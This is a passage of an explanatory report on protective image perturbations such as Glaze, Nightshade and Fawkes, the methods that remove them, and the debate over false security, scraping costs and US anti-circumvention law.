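7. Report results for each person as well as the average, with the number of judgements behind them. Include the worst results and the share of people with no measurable protection.

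8. Design a new adaptive test after every change to the tool. For Glaze 2.1, a fair test has to include methods designed against that version as well as noisy upscaling.

### A protocol for testing removal methods

A removal method can seem to fail because it damages the picture, or seem to work because the protection was already weak. Testers can separate these effects by training on four sets of pictures:

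| Training pictures | Not cleaned | Cleaned |
|---|---|---|
| Unprotected | Best result the opponent could expect | Damage from cleaning alone |
| Protected | Effect of the protection alone | Combined effect of cleaning and any remaining protection |

The difference in the generator's results between the cleaned protected images and the cleaned originals is the best estimate of how much protection is left. The cleaned originals need to be tested on the generator, not just inspected by eye, because it may react to damage that people do not notice.

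1. Use the latest version of each tool at a strength that people would accept, as well as its strongest setting. After their main study, Hönig and colleagues tried noisy upscaling on new versions of Glaze and Mist, but with pictures by only one artist. That is enough to show that removal can work, but not how often.

2. Include people whose faces or styles the generator does not already know. Check this by asking for them by name before any fine-tuning.

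3. Choose the method's settings without looking at the unprotected originals, which a real opponent would not have. If testers try several prompts or settings, they should report the average result as well as the best.

4. Measure the harm that the protection is meant to prevent. For a portrait, that may be whether people recognise the person. For an illustrator, it may be whether buyers would accept the imitation. Automated scores are useful for large tests if the testers first compare them with human judgements on the same kind of picture.

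5. For partly protected collections, compare the cleaned pictures with the unprotected ones alone. If a generator trained only on the unprotected pictures does just as well, removal gives the opponent nothing extra.

6. Record the date and version of any commercial editor or online training service. The company may change it later, and other researchers would then be unable to repeat the test.

7. Give the protection's makers the results and enough detail to reproduce them, then test any improved version. If the removal method still works, report which improvements were tried, without claiming that no protection could resist it.

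## Is an imperfect protection better than none?

An imperfect protection can help someone who would have posted the same pictures anyway, but it can harm someone who posts only because they trust it. The researchers who defeated Fawkes and Glaze worry mostly about people who rely on the protection, while the makers of Glaze worry mostly about people who would post regardless. The makers of Nightshade also aim to make unlicensed scraping more expensive, even if no single picture is safe.

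### The case that false security does harm

Radiya-Dixit and colleagues argue that Fawkes can leave some people with less privacy than if it had never existed. People who care so much about privacy that they would otherwise never put photos of themselves online may post cloaked ones because they trust the tool, and a later recogniser may get past the cloak. Hönig and colleagues make the same argument about artists, who may release work they would otherwise have held back.

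The mistake is hard to undo because, as Hönig and colleagues point out, an artist can replace a picture with a better-protected version, but the old one may survive in a web archive. Their most successful removal methods also used only techniques that existed before the protection tools did, so forgers may have been able to defeat the tools from the day they were released. The tools had been widely covered in the press and downloaded more than a million times. The team argues that users of such widely publicised tools deserve "exceptionally high degrees of confidence" that they work.

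### The comparison with spam filters

The Glaze team took the paper to mean that imperfect protection is worse than none. Hönig and colleagues made the weaker claim that insecure tools may leave artists worse off than if they had been cautious.

The Glaze team replied that antivirus scanners, firewalls and spam filters are valuable although none of them is future-proof. Artists are losing work now, so a tool that works for a while prevents some harm even if someone breaks it later. According to the team, most artists understand that the battle is ongoing and will re-glaze their pictures when an update comes out. The University of Chicago describes Glaze as a way to protect artists until laws and regulations catch up. Jinghui Chen, who worked on IMPRESS, a method for removing such protection, expects these tools to weaken as AI improves but accepts them "as a first step", according to ABC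 News' *Artists are taking things into their own hands to protect their work*.

The comparison with spam filters is limited because no one can update the perturbation in copies of a picture that others already have. When spammers find a way past a filter, its operator can update it before the next message arrives, but re-glazing a picture helps only against opponents who don't already have the older copy. A closer comparison is an encrypted message that someone records and keeps until they can break the cipher.

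Temporary protection is probably worth more to artists than to people avoiding face recognition. An illustrator's style may change enough in five years that the old pictures no longer represent it well, whereas a face changes slowly.

### How much extra publishing is too much?

A simple model shows what the disagreement depends on. Suppose an artist would post 20 pictures without a tool and 50 with one, and a share $a$ of opponents can remove the protection. The average opponent can then use 20 pictures if the artist has no tool and $50a$ if the artist has one. The tool reduces this exposure only if

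$$50a < 20, \quad \text{or} \quad a < 0.4$$

More generally, the tool helps only if $a$ is below the number of pictures posted without it divided by the number posted with it. For an artist who would post 50 pictures either way, the tool helps at any $a$ below 1. For someone who would have posted nothing without the tool, the limit is zero, so their exposure rises if even one opponent can remove the protection. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues have this second person in mind.

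The share also tends to grow. Suppose the artist posts everything at the start, and $a$ is 0.1 in the first year, then 0.3, 0.6 and 0.8 in the next three. The yearly exposures add up to 50 after three years with the tool and 60 without it. After four years, they add up to 90 with the tool and 80 without. In this example, the Glaze team's argument for temporary protection holds over three years but not over four.

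The model leaves out the value of publishing, which is large for most artists. They have to promote their work online, as the hosts of Scientific American's *Inside the Race to Protect Artists from Artificial Intelligence* observe. Let $v$ be the benefit of posting a picture and $h$ the harm if every opponent can use it. The tool then leaves the artist better off if

$$50(v - ah) > 20(v - h), \quad \text{or} \quad a < 0.4 + 0.6\,\frac{v}{h}$$

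If a picture's benefit is half of its possible harm, the limit rises from 0.4 to 0.7. Posting more because of a tool can therefore be reasonable, but it becomes a mistake when the artist underestimates $a$. For example, if a picture has a benefit of 3 and a possible harm of 10, an artist who believes $a$ is 0.1 expects to gain 2 by posting it. If $a$ is really 0.6, the artist loses 3 on average.

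Counting pictures is also a crude way to measure exposure. An artist who posts 20 unprotected pictures has already given a forger about as many as fine-tuning needs, so posting 30 more adds little risk, which favours using the tool. With face recognition, one usable photo can be enough, so the main decision is whether to post at all.

Nobody knows $a$, the share of opponents who succeed, for any of these tools. Hönig and colleagues showed that a forger with little skill could remove the protections, but not how many forgers try to. Removal is also often partial, which $a$ can't represent because it counts each opponent as either succeeding or failing.

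### What users believe and what they pay

The false-security argument depends on people posting more because they trust a tool. That is plausible, but neither Radiya-Dixit and colleagues nor Hönig and colleagues measured it. The Glaze team cites no survey for its statement that artists understand the tool's limits. Nightshade had 250,000 downloads in its first five days, which shows demand but not what users expected from it.

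A survey could help settle this. *Somesite I Used To Crawl* (2024) asked 203 artists who share their work online what they knew about robots.txt, a file that lists the parts of a site web crawlers should leave alone, and whether they would use it. Asking similar questions about Glaze, and counting what people posted before and after they started using it, would test both sides' assumptions.

Users receive mixed information about how well Glaze protects their art. The University of Chicago's page on Glaze warns that a future algorithm may expose art that is protected today, and it links to the two known attacks. It also says that screenshots, resizing, compression and added noise do not break Glaze, although noise alone weakened version 1.1.1 in tests by Hönig and colleagues. A careful reader would learn that the protection is temporary, but might still think that defeating it takes an expert.

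Protection has drawbacks even for users who fully understand it. Artists who work in smooth, flat colours get the most visible damage and the least protection, because the changes show most on such pictures and, as the Glaze team found, removal works best on them.

Glazing also takes computing time, about seven minutes per picture on an ordinary processor. A portfolio of 500 pictures takes more than 58 hours, and re-glazing it after an update takes just as long. The Glaze team learned after the launch that many artists work mainly on phones and tablets. In August 2023 it opened WebGlaze, a free online version that runs on rented graphics cards. Research grants pay for it, and artists need an invitation, which only those who do not use generative AI can get.

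### Raising the cost of scraping

According to *New Nightshade Tool Makes Art Into Poison for Generative AI Image Engines* (2024), Nightshade's developers say that the tool puts "a small incremental price" on each picture scraped without permission, so that licensing becomes a realistic alternative. Ben Zhao, who developed Nightshade with Shan and colleagues, compared it to putting hot sauce in a lunch so that nobody steals the lunch from the office fridge.

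Shan and colleagues argue that existing opt-outs are weak because compliance is voluntary and outsiders cannot reliably detect violations. Large companies have promised to respect robots.txt, but smaller ones have little reason to. Image owners also don't know which sites a company will scrape, so they need a perturbation that works even if only a few of their pictures end up in the training data.

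A generator is difficult to repair once it has learned from altered pictures. In one test, a generator learned from 500 altered pictures and then trained on 200,000 clean ones, and the attack still succeeded 84% of the time. Shan and colleagues argue that the company that trained the generator would have few options except going back to an older version. It would therefore be better to filter the data before training, but that would mean checking millions or billions of pictures.

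General-purpose filters did badly in tests. One filter, which discarded pictures with an unusually high training loss, caught 47% of the altered pictures and wrongly flagged 10% of the ordinary ones. With 300 altered pictures per concept, 159 got through, which was more than enough to corrupt the concept. In a collection of 600 million pictures, the same filter would remove about 60 million ordinary ones.

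LightShed's near-perfect detection of Nightshade pictures weakened this argument. A rough estimate shows how cheap such a check could be. Shan and colleagues put the cost of training the first version of Stable Diffusion at 150,000 hours on graphics processors, or $600,000, which is $4 per hour. Suppose a detector checks ten pictures per second on one processor:

$$\frac{600{,}000{,}000}{10 \times 3{,}600} \approx 16{,}700 \text{ hours} \approx \$67{,}000$$

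Running the detector would add about 11% to the cost of training. Licensing the same pictures at one cent each would cost $6 million. The detector's speed and the licence fee are assumptions, but the detector would have to be about 90 times slower before licensing became cheaper.

Without a detector, the company would have to clean every picture. At ten seconds per picture, this would take about 1.7 million hours, 11 times as long as the training itself. The cost of cleaning can therefore deter the company only if the perturbations are hard to detect. A new version of Nightshade might restore this deterrent until someone trains a new detector.

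Face recognition companies give up even less to resist cloaks. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues describe a system that uses its most accurate recogniser first and a more resistant one only when the first has low confidence. They set it up so that fewer than 2% of ordinary photos needed both. The system resisted the cloaks and was at least as accurate on ordinary photos as the most accurate recogniser alone.

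### Detection as an opt-out

Shan and colleagues argue that if a company detects Nightshade in pictures and discards them, the perturbation has worked as a "do-not-train" mark. Unlike robots.txt, which applies only to the site that hosts it, the mark stays in a picture when a fan reposts it elsewhere, unless the new site's processing removes the perturbation.

But a mark that companies can easily detect does little to make them pay. Suppose 60,000 of the 600 million pictures carry Nightshade. If the company discards them, it loses only 0.01% of its data, so it has no reason to buy licences. The artists have kept their own work out of the generator, but the company can keep scraping everyone else's.

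The company can also clean the marked pictures and use them. Hanna Foerster, who led the work on LightShed, told the University of Cambridge that artists who use Nightshade "are still at risk" of having their work used without consent. A company that ignores a written opt-out has no obvious reason to respect one hidden in the pixels, though it might discard the pictures if cleaning them takes too much work. A forger who wants to imitate one artist can't discard them, because the forger needs that artist's pictures.

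Trying to avoid face recognition can put people in danger if the attempt is detected. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues warn that the police might single out people whose photos show signs of it.

### Does US law forbid removal?

If removing a perturbation were illegal, even a weak protection could discourage companies that fear lawsuits. Section 1201 of US copyright law forbids circumventing a technological measure that "effectively controls access" to a copyrighted work (U.S. Copyright Office, *Copyright Protection and Management Systems*). Circumventing includes removing, deactivating or impairing such a measure without permission, according to the overview in the Office's *Section 1201 of Title 17*. Removing a perturbation from a picture seems to fit that description.

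It is much less clear that a perturbation controls access. Under the statute, a measure controls access if it ordinarily requires people to apply information, a process or a treatment, with the owner's authority, to gain access to the work. A password easily qualifies. But anyone can open and view a Glazed picture, and the perturbation affects only what a model learns from the copy.

Lawsuits over scraped YouTube videos raise a similar question, because anyone can watch the videos but YouTube restricts downloading. Chambers' *DMCA Section 1201 Claims* reports the defendants' argument that these restrictions control copying rather than access, so bypassing them does not violate section 1201(a). A federal court in California read the access rule this narrowly in *Hattler v. Ashton* (2017), but the plaintiffs in the newer cases disagree.

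A perturbation is probably a weaker case than YouTube's restrictions, since it doesn't prevent copying either. An artist could argue that a model has no real access to a work it misperceives, but Glaze mainly hides the style, and the LightShed paper notes that copyright protects specific expression, not style.

As of December 2026, there appears to be no court ruling or official Copyright Office view on whether removing a protective perturbation violates section 1201. The answer could matter because a circumvention claim might succeed even where an ordinary copyright claim fails. Authors Alliance's *Suno, Yout, Perplexity AI and §1201* (2025) reports that copyright owners are trying section 1201 claims because courts have become more open to treating AI training as fair use, which needs no permission. Authors Alliance opposes making AI development depend on permission.

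### Opt-outs, platform rules and laws

Written opt-outs take almost no effort and don't alter the image. Their main weakness is that they depend on the company's cooperation. An artist who hosts a portfolio on someone else's platform usually can't edit that site's robots.txt, so the platform's rules matter more.

After the 3D-art company KitBash bought the portfolio site ArtStation in August 2026, the new owners announced that they would make protection against AI training the default (Plunkett, 2026, *ArtStation Has New Owners*). A platform-wide default covers artists who have never heard of robots.txt or Glaze, but it does not stop scrapers that ignore it, and ArtStation's came after years of scraping. Most reactions Plunkett saw from professional artists were between "finally" and "fine, but it's too late".

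A platform could require a login, which would block simple scrapers and fit section 1201 better than a perturbation does. But the login would also hide the work from potential clients, and a determined opponent could open an account.

Companies that develop generators can limit imitation too. OpenAI added safeguards that block some requests for the styles of living artists, but the LightShed team warns that other companies may not cooperate. Some companies also have a commercial reason to use licensed pictures, whether or not anyone uses Nightshade. Adobe, Shutterstock and Getty Images, among others, promise to cover customers' legal costs for generators trained only on pictures the companies have the right to use, which gives business customers a reason to choose those generators.

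For face recognition, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues conclude that people need legislation instead of better cloaks. A law would work only if it were enforced, and a stalker might ignore it. But it could restrict how companies and the police use photos they have already collected, which no new perturbation can change.
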